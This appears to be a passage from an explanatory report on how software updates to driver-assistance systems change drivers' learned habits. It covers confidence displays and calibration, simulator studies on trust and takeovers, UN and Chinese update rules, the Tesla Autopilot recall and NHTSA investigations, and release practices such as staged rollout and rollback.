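A driver who goes only by the light catches about 79% of errors on every kind of road. The update halves the car's errors, so it halves the number she misses, wherever the new errors occur. But she no longer uses what she knew about wet roads, so with the old version she is much worse off than a driver with no display.

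She does best if she watches closely both in the rain and whenever the light comes on. The update then does her no harm. All of this depends on the light coming on as reliably for new kinds of errors as for old ones. If it came on for only a quarter of the errors on dry roads after the update, she would miss about 39 errors even if she used both cues.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. To check this, engineers sort test cases by stated confidence and count the errors at each level. These invented figures describe the updated car, with the yellow light on at the two lower levels:

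| Stated confidence | Situations | Errors | Actual success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 9,500 | 50 | 99.5% | 0 |
| 90% | 400 | 80 | 80% | 10 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 30% | 40 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each level by its share of all cases:

*ECE* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |stated confidenceₖ − actual successₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of cases at level *k* and *N* is the total. The updated car's result is about 0.8 points, which looks excellent, but at the lowest level the car displays 70% and fails more than twice as often as it succeeds. Easy situations dominate this average, as they do the compatibility score, so engineers need to look at each level separately.

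A display can also be well calibrated without being useful. This car handles 98% of situations correctly, so a display that always showed "98%" would have zero calibration error but never help the driver decide when to watch. She needs a number that drops noticeably when the car is about to fail.

Developers can correct poor calibration after training. The simplest way is to replace each stated figure with the success rate measured on a separate set of test cases, so that "70%" in the table becomes "30%". Another common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant *T* before turning them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, a raw score *z* gives the probability

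*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

A score of 3 gives 95% with *T* = 1 and 82% with *T* = 2. Developers choose the *T* that best fits the separate test cases. A *T* above 1 makes an overconfident network less confident without changing any yes to a no, because every probability stays on the same side of 50%. It also leaves the order of the cases unchanged. If the network gives a strip of tar a higher probability of being a lane line than it gives a real lane line, it will still do so after recalibration.

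### What happened to trust in the simulator

Two experiments in 2013 tested simple displays. Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers use an automated car in simulated snow, and showed some of them seven bars indicating the car's ability to keep driving. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed a symbol of an uncertain face in the instrument cluster when a situation was unclear.

The face raised drivers' trust in the car, while the bars lowered it. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) also notes this contrast in its review of earlier work. Neither change is good in itself. A driver who trusts the car less on average may still trust it too much on the one road where it fails, so it is more useful to know whether her trust rises and falls with the car's ability.

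Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Automation Transparency* by having 34 people ride in a simulated car for 20 minutes on a British motorway at 70 mph while they did a visual search task on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to 91. One of the two conditions added a display of the car's "heartbeat", which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. During the drive, the experimenter repeatedly asked participants to rate their trust in the car as a percentage.

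Only the people with the heartbeat display trusted the car less as visibility fell, although the others could see the same fog through the windscreen. The others may not have known that fog disturbs a car's sensors, or may have been too busy with the tablet to think about it. Either way, drivers learned something useful from the display about a condition they could already see.

### Takeover time and quality

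Near the end of the drive in Kunze and colleagues' study, after 40 seconds of the thickest fog, the car raised an alarm seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so the driver could not simply swerve.

| | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| First steering or pedal input after the alarm | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
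| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

Time to collision is how long it would take to hit the other vehicle if neither changed its speed or course. The difference in reaction time is not statistically significant, but the other two differences are. Drivers with the display therefore reacted at about the same time as those without it, but handled the situation better. They probably knew more about the traffic around them. When Kunze and colleagues froze the simulation midway through the drive and asked what was happening on the road, the display group answered more questions correctly.

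Drivers also did better with the displays in the 2013 studies. In Helldin and colleagues' study, drivers with the bars took control sooner when they needed to. In the study by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision when the automation failed.

Later work suggests that how the car shows its confidence matters. *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, by Shull, Gaspar and colleagues, compared three-stage confidence feedback with no feedback. Sound combined with a picture seemed to improve later takeovers more than the picture alone. In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, the car showed a separate uncertainty for each function. Less experienced drivers benefited most, and in interviews, the extra workload came up as a main obstacle.

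Showing a confidence value can also slow the driver's decision. Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022), in *Can you rely on me?*, tested 49 people in a simulated car that could not predict what a pedestrian would do. Drivers could enter their own decision to stop or drive on. They took longer to do so when the car displayed its intended decision with a confidence value, and longest when that value was low. They also trusted the system less and found it less usable with the confidence value than without it. The delay does no harm if the pedestrian is far away, but it could be dangerous if she is already stepping off the kerb and the driver should be braking.

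### What drivers do while the display is calm

A confidence display can make drivers more careful in some situations and less careful in others. In Helldin and colleagues' study, drivers who had the uncertainty bars looked away from the road more than those who didn't, although they also took over sooner. They seem to have taken high confidence to mean that they could do something else. That may be acceptable in a car that lets its driver stop supervising, but at Level 2 the driver has to keep watching, and a display showing high confidence would encourage her to look away.

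Drivers behaved differently in Kunze and colleagues' study. Those with the heartbeat display solved fewer search tasks than those without it, even in clear weather, partly because they kept checking the display. In the last 40 seconds before the alarm, they shifted about 22% of their time from the tablet to other things, mostly the road. Drivers without the display did not significantly change how they divided their attention.

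The largest of these studies found no such benefit from a display alone. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, had 215 people watch short documentaries during a 14-minute simulated drive in a Level 3 car. The films appeared on a transparent screen in the driver's view of the road. Beside the film, one group saw bars that grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. For another group, the picture gave way to a message to check the environment whenever uncertainty was high. A third group had both, and a fourth had only the film. Eye tracking worked for 209 people:

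| Group | Seconds looking at the film screen | Of these, seconds outside high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Film only | 473 | 430 |
| Bars | 512 | 465 |
| Interruptions | 376 | 352 |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 | 332 |

The difference between the bars and the film alone could easily be due to chance. But interruptions reduced viewing by 97 seconds, 78 of them while the film was playing. Drivers went on checking the road after the picture came back, so the interruption worked partly as a reminder. They didn't remember significantly less of the films or rate the system as less usable.

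Drivers who look at the road more often do not necessarily supervise the car better. Participants also had to press a button whenever they noticed a planted road sign, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many signs they noticed or how fast they responded. Gerber and colleagues also did not test a takeover. Still, a manufacturer might help drivers more by briefly blanking the entertainment screen than by adding another coloured bar.

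In both experiments, people set the uncertainty level instead of the car's software. Kunze and colleagues tied it directly to the fog. Gerber and colleagues averaged the ratings of 18 experts who had watched the whole drive on video. The experiments therefore show how drivers respond to a sensible signal, but they didn't test whether a car could produce one.

*Sometimes right sometimes wrong* tested how the accuracy of a car's confidence display affects drivers, using a simulator and 20 people. Drivers made more correct takeover decisions, and trusted the car more, when the confidence it displayed matched its actual reliability. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a display's usefulness depends on how well it is calibrated.

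### Confidence in decisions outside driving

Experiments with on-screen advice can test separately whether people follow a confidence figure and whether following it improves their decisions, two questions that driving studies tend to mix. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain income. People who saw the AI model's confidence relied on the model more when the figure was high and less when it was low, but this did not make their decisions more accurate.

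Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks. If a person is unsure about the same cases as the model, a low confidence score correctly makes her doubt its answer but doesn't help her find a better one. A driver usually has some of that extra knowledge. She can still see where the road goes when worn paint lowers the lane finder's confidence, for example. In thick fog she may see no better than the car does, and the best response to low confidence is then to slow down, whoever is steering.

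More recent experiments have tested what happens when the confidence figures are wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that such figures led people to rely on an AI system at the wrong times, and that people had difficulty noticing the figures were wrong. Telling them about the poor calibration helped them notice, but then they relied on the system too little, and their decisions did not improve. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023), people bet on an AI system's answers. A few answers with misleading confidence were enough to damage trust and performance, and both recovered very slowly.

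If a car shows high confidence but is wrong a few times, the driver may stop using the confidence display for a long time, even after the manufacturer has fixed it.

### Unfamiliar situations

The yellow light helps most with errors the commuter does not expect, but a network's confidence is least reliable for those errors. A network learns to separate the examples in its training data. It still has to produce a probability for an input unlike any of them, and that probability can be high. If shining tar looks enough like fresh paint, the car will follow the tar with the light off.

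Recalibration doesn't solve this, because developers choose the correction using test cases they already have. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested image, text and advertising models on data increasingly different from their training data. Calibration generally got worse as the difference grew, and corrections chosen after training using ordinary data were not enough to prevent this. Ensembles did better, but they may be impractical in a car.

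The same problem makes rare failures at high confidence hard to measure. If the car is right 99.99% of the time when it shows its highest confidence level, 10,000 test cases at that level will contain one error on average. A set that size can't show whether the true failure rate is one or three in 10,000. Engineers would need far more recorded driving, including enough low sun and tar to see how the car handles them.

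### What would the number refer to?

A lane finder gives a yes-or-no answer, so its confidence has a clear meaning. Confidence in a lane change is harder to define, because the car has to find the lines, detect the vehicles beside it, predict where they will go, choose a path and follow it. If each of these five steps succeeds 98% of the time, the manoeuvre succeeds between 90% and 98% of the time, depending on how often the failures coincide. This calculation assumes that engineers can define success at each step, but a system that turns camera images directly into a path may not have separate steps.

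Engineers could instead train a separate model on recordings of past takeovers to predict whether the driver will have to intervene in the next ten seconds. But the commuter intervenes almost only on wet roads, so a model trained on her takeovers would rarely warn her about anything else.

The car could also show what it is about to do instead of how sure it is. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* cites a study in which displaying the car's planned path increased trust, while displaying the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load. A planned path also helps with supervision, because a driver who is looking can see the mistake without any confidence figure if the path bends towards the tar.

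### Warnings that come too late or too often

Fog builds up over minutes, so Kunze and colleagues' drivers saw the highest reading 40 seconds before the alarm. The warning for a strip of tar would be much shorter. If the lane finder's confidence drops 60 metres before the tar, a car travelling at 110 km/h reaches it in about two seconds. Drivers in the simulator experiment with the bend took more than a second to steer, so the commuter would have less than a second left to correct the car, even if she noticed the light at once.

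One option is to alert the driver before asking her to take over. Tekkesinoglu and others tested this in a simulated online study with 60 people. Stress, fatigue and trust had stronger effects on how well people responded when there was no early alert. *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* uses a similar notice, which asks the driver only to be especially vigilant because she may soon have to take control. Its 32-minute test drive included 16 stretches where the car might lose track of the lane, one every two minutes.

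An early warning has to rely on weaker signs of trouble, so more of the warnings will be unnecessary. The display in the calibration table is a favorable case for the commuter, since 30% of its 500 yellow lights accompany an error. If the car had to show 5,000 lights to cover the same 150 errors, 97 in every 100 would be false alarms, and she might well stop reacting to them. Even with both cues, she has to catch at least 80% of the dry-road errors that the light covers, or she will miss more errors after the update than the 26.5 she missed before it without a display.

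The confidence level below which the car warns the driver is partly a policy choice, as *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* notes about its own threshold. The effects of a poorly chosen threshold may be hard to undo. In *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, drivers remained sceptical of alerts after several errors, especially when the system was only 80% or 60% reliable. Later accurate warnings raised their trust a little, but not to the level of drivers whose system had been highly reliable.

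The display takes attention too. Before the alarm, drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat, and they reported significantly more effort than the other group. They particularly disliked having to check it for changes. Few people would keep checking it over months of uneventful commuting. A sound doesn't have to be checked, but it is harder to ignore when it is wrong, so some owners may switch it off.

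### When an update changes what "80%" means

Drivers learn what a confidence figure means from what usually happens when it appears, rather than reading it as a statistician would. If the car nearly always handles the situation when it shows "80%", they will come to treat "80%" as safe, even though a failure in one of every five situations would be alarming.

Suppose the old software understates its ability. When it displays "80%", it succeeds 95% of the time, and when it displays "60%", it succeeds 80% of the time. She has learned to relax at "80%" and above, where she catches 30% of errors, and to watch closely below that, where she catches 95%. The manufacturer then recalibrates the display so that every figure is correct. It changes nothing else. For 1,000 situations of each kind, the result is as follows:

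| Actual success | Display before | Display after | Errors | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | "80%" | "95%" | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| 80% | "60%" | "80%" | 200 | 10 | 140 |
| Both together | | | 250 | 45 | 175 |

The car steers exactly as it did before the update and makes the same 250 errors. But when it shows "80%", it now fails four times as often as it used to at that figure, and the driver still relaxes out of habit. The number of errors she doesn't catch nearly quadruples.

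An engineer would not detect the problem from the usual measurements. The compatibility score is 1, and the calibration error falls from 17.5 points to zero, which would suggest a harmless release with a much better display.

A change in the other direction would make her more cautious than necessary. If the update lowered figures that had been too high, she would see "60%" in situations where she used to glance at the navigation screen. She would miss fewer errors for a while but take over unnecessarily more often, and she might conclude that the car had become worse.

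Retraining can cause the same problem even if nobody means to change the display. A new network may be more confident than the old one, so the figures rise unless engineers recalibrate it. This also affects a yellow light that comes on when confidence falls below a threshold. If the threshold stays at 95% while the network becomes more confident, the light comes on less often, and the driver has less reason than before to trust the car when the light is off.

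Manufacturers could avoid much of this by keeping each signal's meaning constant and adjusting every new version to match. In the example, the engineers could have kept the old scale, displaying "80%" for a success rate of 95%. That would preserve the commuter's habits but mislead anyone new to the car. Colours are easier to keep constant because they don't show a number. Green could always stand for at least 99.5% success, whatever figure the latest network produces internally. If the manufacturer wants to switch to correct percentages, it could change the look of the display at the same time, so that drivers have a reason to relearn the scale.

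Keeping the overall success rate at each confidence level the same after an update still isn't enough. Suppose the car makes 50 errors while showing green, both before and after the update, in the same number of situations. Before the update, 45 of the errors happen on wet roads and 5 on dry ones. Afterwards, 5 happen on wet roads and 45 on dry ones. Green's overall success rate hasn't changed, but a driver who watches closely in the rain would miss about 6 of these errors before the update and 32 after it. To detect this problem before release, engineers would have to check each colour's success rate separately for dry and wet roads, and for any other condition that drivers use to decide when to look up.

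## What do rules and release practice require when an update changes how a car drives?

None of the main rules requires a manufacturer to find out what drivers have learned from the old version before sending them a new one. UN rules require the manufacturer to check that the updated car still meets its approval and to tell the owner what has changed. China also requires carmakers to file updates with the government before release. In the United States, the regulator mostly acts after crashes. Manufacturers can limit the harm through their release practices, but most of these practices are voluntary.

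### Checking an update before release

Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, including the EU's members, Britain and Japan, rely on type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), extends this check to software updates. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, which systems it may affect, and whether the type-approved ones still meet their requirements. It must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation, and determine whether the original test results still cover the changed car.

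The regulation comes closest to comparing versions when it requires the manufacturer to record whether an update adds or alters functions compared with the car's state at registration. If the car is on its twentieth release, its driver may barely remember the software it had then. The record also covers what the car can do, not where it fails. In the invented example, the incompatible update adds no function and halves the car's errors, so its engineers could complete all this paperwork honestly and still nearly double the errors the commuter fails to catch.

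Before an over-the-air update, the owner must be able to learn its purpose and "any changes implemented by the update on vehicle functions". Afterwards, the owner must be able to find out whether the update succeeded, what it changed and whether the user manual has changed. A note about "better lane keeping" could arguably meet these requirements without mentioning the new errors on dry roads.

Amendments to UN Regulation 156 became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). They update the rules on software identification numbers, according to *UN R156* (2025), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Better identification can help an investigator determine which software version a car was running.

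### What the rule on driver assistance adds

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies specifically to Level 2 systems. Its introduction describes the problem: "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it, and the less closely she supervises it over time. Manufacturers must therefore have strategies against overreliance. But they demonstrate these strategies by meeting the regulation's requirements for driver information, monitoring and warnings, and don't have to show where experienced drivers have stopped watching.

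The regulation's original version sets the following deadlines for responding to a driver who keeps looking away. The distances assume a steady 110 km/h.

| Time looking away | Latest permitted response | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | Instruction to take control immediately | 397 m |
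| 18 s | Car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 550 m |

The commuter glances at her navigation screen for only a few seconds at a time, so she may never trigger the first request. The manufacturer must also address repeated short glances, but the regulation leaves the details to the company. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. Such monitoring would not have identified the test-track drivers who looked straight at an obstacle and expected the car to deal with it.

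A requirement called controllability gives approval authorities a better basis for questioning such an update. The driver must be able to correct the system's actions safely, and the manufacturer has to take the driver's likely reaction time into account. An approval authority could reasonably ask whose reaction time the company used. A test driver who knows that a fault is coming will react sooner than a commuter who has driven the same dry road for a year without trouble. However, the regulation does not require the company to test such commuters.

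The manufacturer must also declare the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions within which it is designed to help, and justify any boundary the system cannot detect. A carmaker that knew about the strip of tar would therefore have to deal with it, but one that had never compared the two versions in low sun would not know there was anything to declare.

Owners must get free, non-technical material on the system's capabilities and limits, in addition to the manual. The regulation does not require this material to cover what has changed since the previous version. UNECE also admits that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand it.

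When a manufacturer modifies the vehicle type, it must notify the authority, which can extend the approval, demand more tests or require a new approval. Vehicles belong to the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects such as the system's characteristics and design. Switching from radar to cameras would presumably count as a modification. Whether retraining a network counts as one is less clear if its structure and stated limits stay the same.

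### What the yearly reports would show

The manufacturer must tell the authority as soon as practical about any crash it learns of that caused an injury needing medical assistance or set off an airbag, if the system was on during the crash or in the five seconds before it. It must then investigate whether the system contributed. Once a year, it must report the number of such crashes, the distance driven, how often cars had to stop for an unresponsive driver, and how often the system switched itself off because of a failure or a system boundary.

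If the system changed significantly during the year, "the report shall differentiate the changes of the system". This is the most useful provision for detecting an incompatible update, because an authority could compare crashes per kilometre before and after the update.

But the required figures leave out what happens before a crash. Carmakers don't have to report how often drivers take over, on which kinds of road, or how long drivers had been looking away when the system erred. If the commuter drifts over a line on an empty road and the car recovers, that error isn't in the report. The company also has some discretion over which changes count as significant.

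Regulators have meanwhile extended what these systems may do. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes a first series of amendments that allows the car to start manoeuvres itself and to skip requests for the driver to hold the wheel. The World Forum, the UN body that adopts these rules, approved a second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. It covers manoeuvres the car starts itself on roads other than motorways, and it strengthens driver monitoring. Such amendments bind countries only after a six-month period for objections, so the second series cannot take effect before December 2026.

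GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the meeting records for these changes and mentions no data on how drivers had adapted. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier series before amending the regulation again, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group answered that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the last one. Norway also worried that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring these systems too close to automated driving.

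### China

China, which does not apply these UN regulations, has moved towards checking updates in advance. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before releasing them. Carmakers need approval to add automated driving through an update, and they must treat an update that corrects a safety defect as a recall. A national standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to newly approved vehicle types since January 2026 and covers mostly the same topics as Regulation 156.

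After a fatal crash in March 2025 involving a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, the ministry called carmakers to a meeting. It told them to test these systems thoroughly, make their limits clear and stop exaggerating what the systems could do. According to press reports, it also wanted carmakers to release fewer updates and stop testing unfinished functions on customers.

These demands would help drivers even though they do not mention mental models. A driver who gets two updates a year has more time to learn each version than one who gets twelve. But a carmaker can file an update, test it well and describe its limits accurately without checking whether the new errors occur in situations where drivers have stopped watching for them.

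### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars without the government approving each vehicle type in advance, and no federal standard sets how well a Level 2 system has to steer. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate a system and seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. Companies must report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash. The report form has a field for the software version, but companies have been able to keep the version out of the public record as confidential.

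NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. It reviewed 956 crashes and found three patterns in 467 of them. In 211, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as rain. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

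On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. It reported a defect to NHTSA: Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall to end the investigation. An over-the-air update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver used the steering function away from motorways, and suspended drivers from using that function if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

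The update also added a setting that let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. Under the default setting, one pull started cruise control and a second added automatic steering. If the driver then turned the wheel firmly, automatic steering stopped but cruise control kept the car moving. A driver who didn't notice could believe the car was still steering, which may explain some of the 111 crashes. With the single-pull setting, turning the wheel stopped both functions, so the loss of speed would help the driver notice.

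This remedy directly addressed a mistaken belief about the car, but it was optional and the owner could switch it back. Drivers would have noticed the more frequent warnings without being told, but they had to find the new setting in a menu. Those used to the old arrangement had to learn that nudging the wheel now switched off cruise control as well.

Drivers could still get around the stricter checks. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, found soon after the update that Autopilot worked with the cabin camera covered. No published study seems to have measured ordinary drivers' attention before and after the recall. The IIHS study of Autopilot's reminders suggests that many drivers would have learned the new timing within weeks, but that would show only that they could pass the car's checks.

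In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could deliver. It linked this gap to at least 13 fatal crashes. The same day, it opened a new investigation into whether the recall had been adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. It later told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. Without figures for distance driven, we can't tell from those crashes whether the update reduced the risk. NHTSA had published no conclusion by the end of 2025.

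So a US regulator has treated drivers' beliefs as part of a safety defect. But it did so more than two years after it began investigating, and its concern was drivers who trusted Autopilot too much in general, not habits that an update had made wrong.

### Full Self-Driving under investigation

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency planned to examine any updates that affected how the system performed in poor visibility, including when and why Tesla made them and how it assessed their effect on safety. That history could help show whether the system had always handled low sun poorly or had got worse after drivers learned to trust it in those conditions. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to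 a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars.

A second investigation, from October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane while using the system. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to step in.

### Releasing an update in stages

A manufacturer can send an update to a small share of its cars and check for problems before sending it to the rest. Tesla did this with the test version of Full Self-Driving, which it gave to selected owners before offering it more widely.

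Suppose a million drivers like the commuter have the old software, and the manufacturer first gives the incompatible update to 1% of them. If it finds the problem in that group, it limits the harm to 10,000 drivers. But releasing updates this way also delays good ones for the other 990,000. While waiting for the compatible update from the example, each of those drivers misses 10 more errors per 10,000 situations than she would with it.

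The first group also has to be large enough for a difference in crashes to show. If one uncaught error in 10,000 leads to a reportable crash, 10,000 drivers would have about 27 crashes with the old version over the several months of the example and 49 with the new one, a difference the company should notice. With only 1,000 drivers, the expected numbers fall to 2.7 and 4.9, and even the old version would produce five or more crashes about 13% of the time. The company would get a usable answer sooner from records of where drivers looked and when they corrected the car.

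Who receives the update first matters just as much. Tesla favoured owners with high safety scores for its test version. These owners may well watch the car closely everywhere, and drivers who do that benefit even from the incompatible update. A trial with them would therefore make the update look successful, though it would harm the commuter. To measure the effect on habits, a company has to choose ordinary owners at random and avoid alerting them so strongly that they stop behaving as they normally would.

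### Going back, waiting or refusing

Rollback means reinstalling the earlier version when the new one causes problems. Tesla did this in October 2021, when version 10.3 of its test software caused false collision warnings and sometimes unexpected braking. It began withdrawing the version within about a day, soon released a corrected one, and formally recalled 11,704 cars. Owners noticed that fault at once, but a less obvious one, such as a fault that appears on dry roads in low sun, could go unnoticed for months.

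Returning to an old version late also carries a risk. If the commuter has become less watchful in the rain since the update, and now catches only 30% of errors in all conditions, she would miss 280 errors with the old version and 140 with the new one. A company that returns to an old version after several months therefore has to warn drivers as carefully as it would about a new one. The old version may also lack a safety or security fix.

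Regulation 156 requires that a car be able to restore its previous software or enter a safe state if an installation fails or is interrupted. It doesn't give owners the right to restore the previous software when a successful update changes how the car drives.

Letting drivers defer an update protects them from changes at bad times. The commuter, for example, might not want new steering software the night before a long holiday drive. Owners who never install the update keep a mental model that fits their car, but they also keep the old version's faults. A company that releases monthly and allows three months' delay has at least four versions on the road, and investigators, dealers and anyone who borrows a car have to know which one it runs.

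Tesla owners can already postpone an update, but one update may contain both a security fix and a change to how the car steers. A carmaker could separate the two, install urgent fixes promptly and give drivers more choice over the rest. This would not work when the fix itself changes how the car drives, as when Tesla stopped its cars from rolling through stop signs.

### Fewer updates

Less frequent releases give drivers more time to benefit from what they relearn. If the commuter kept her old habits for three months after the incompatible update, she would need about seven months from the update to make up for the extra errors she missed, even if no other update changed where the errors occur.

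A company that releases twice a year has to put more changes in each update. Lessons for drivers are then longer, engineers may find it harder to tell which change caused a new fault, and improvements reach drivers later. A company could compromise by fixing urgent problems at any time but replacing the networks that interpret the road only at set intervals. Apart from the pressure on Chinese carmakers, there is little public evidence that companies hold back driving updates so that owners can adapt.

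### Watching the driver more closely after a change

A car could also monitor its driver more strictly for a while after an update. Regulation 171 already permits this, because its time limits are maximums. A car that normally reacts after five seconds could react after two during the first weeks after an update.

If the stricter warnings raised the commuter's catch rate on dry roads from 30% to 70%, she would miss 25 errors with the incompatible update, slightly fewer than the 26.5 before it. The warnings would help even if nobody knew where the new errors were, unlike a lesson about low sun and tar.

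The stricter warnings would annoy drivers, and some would switch the system off. The warning period also has to cover enough driving in each kind of condition. If it rained for the first two weeks, the stricter warnings could end before the commuter had driven much on dry roads. A period based on distance driven on each kind of road would suit her better than a fixed number of weeks.

No carmaker appears to have published a policy of this kind, and none of the rules described here requires one. The Autopilot recall permanently tightened driver monitoring in response to crashes. In 2024, Tesla relaxed monitoring in Full Self-Driving and stopped regularly asking drivers to touch the wheel while the cabin camera could see them watching the road. It needed no US approval for that change.
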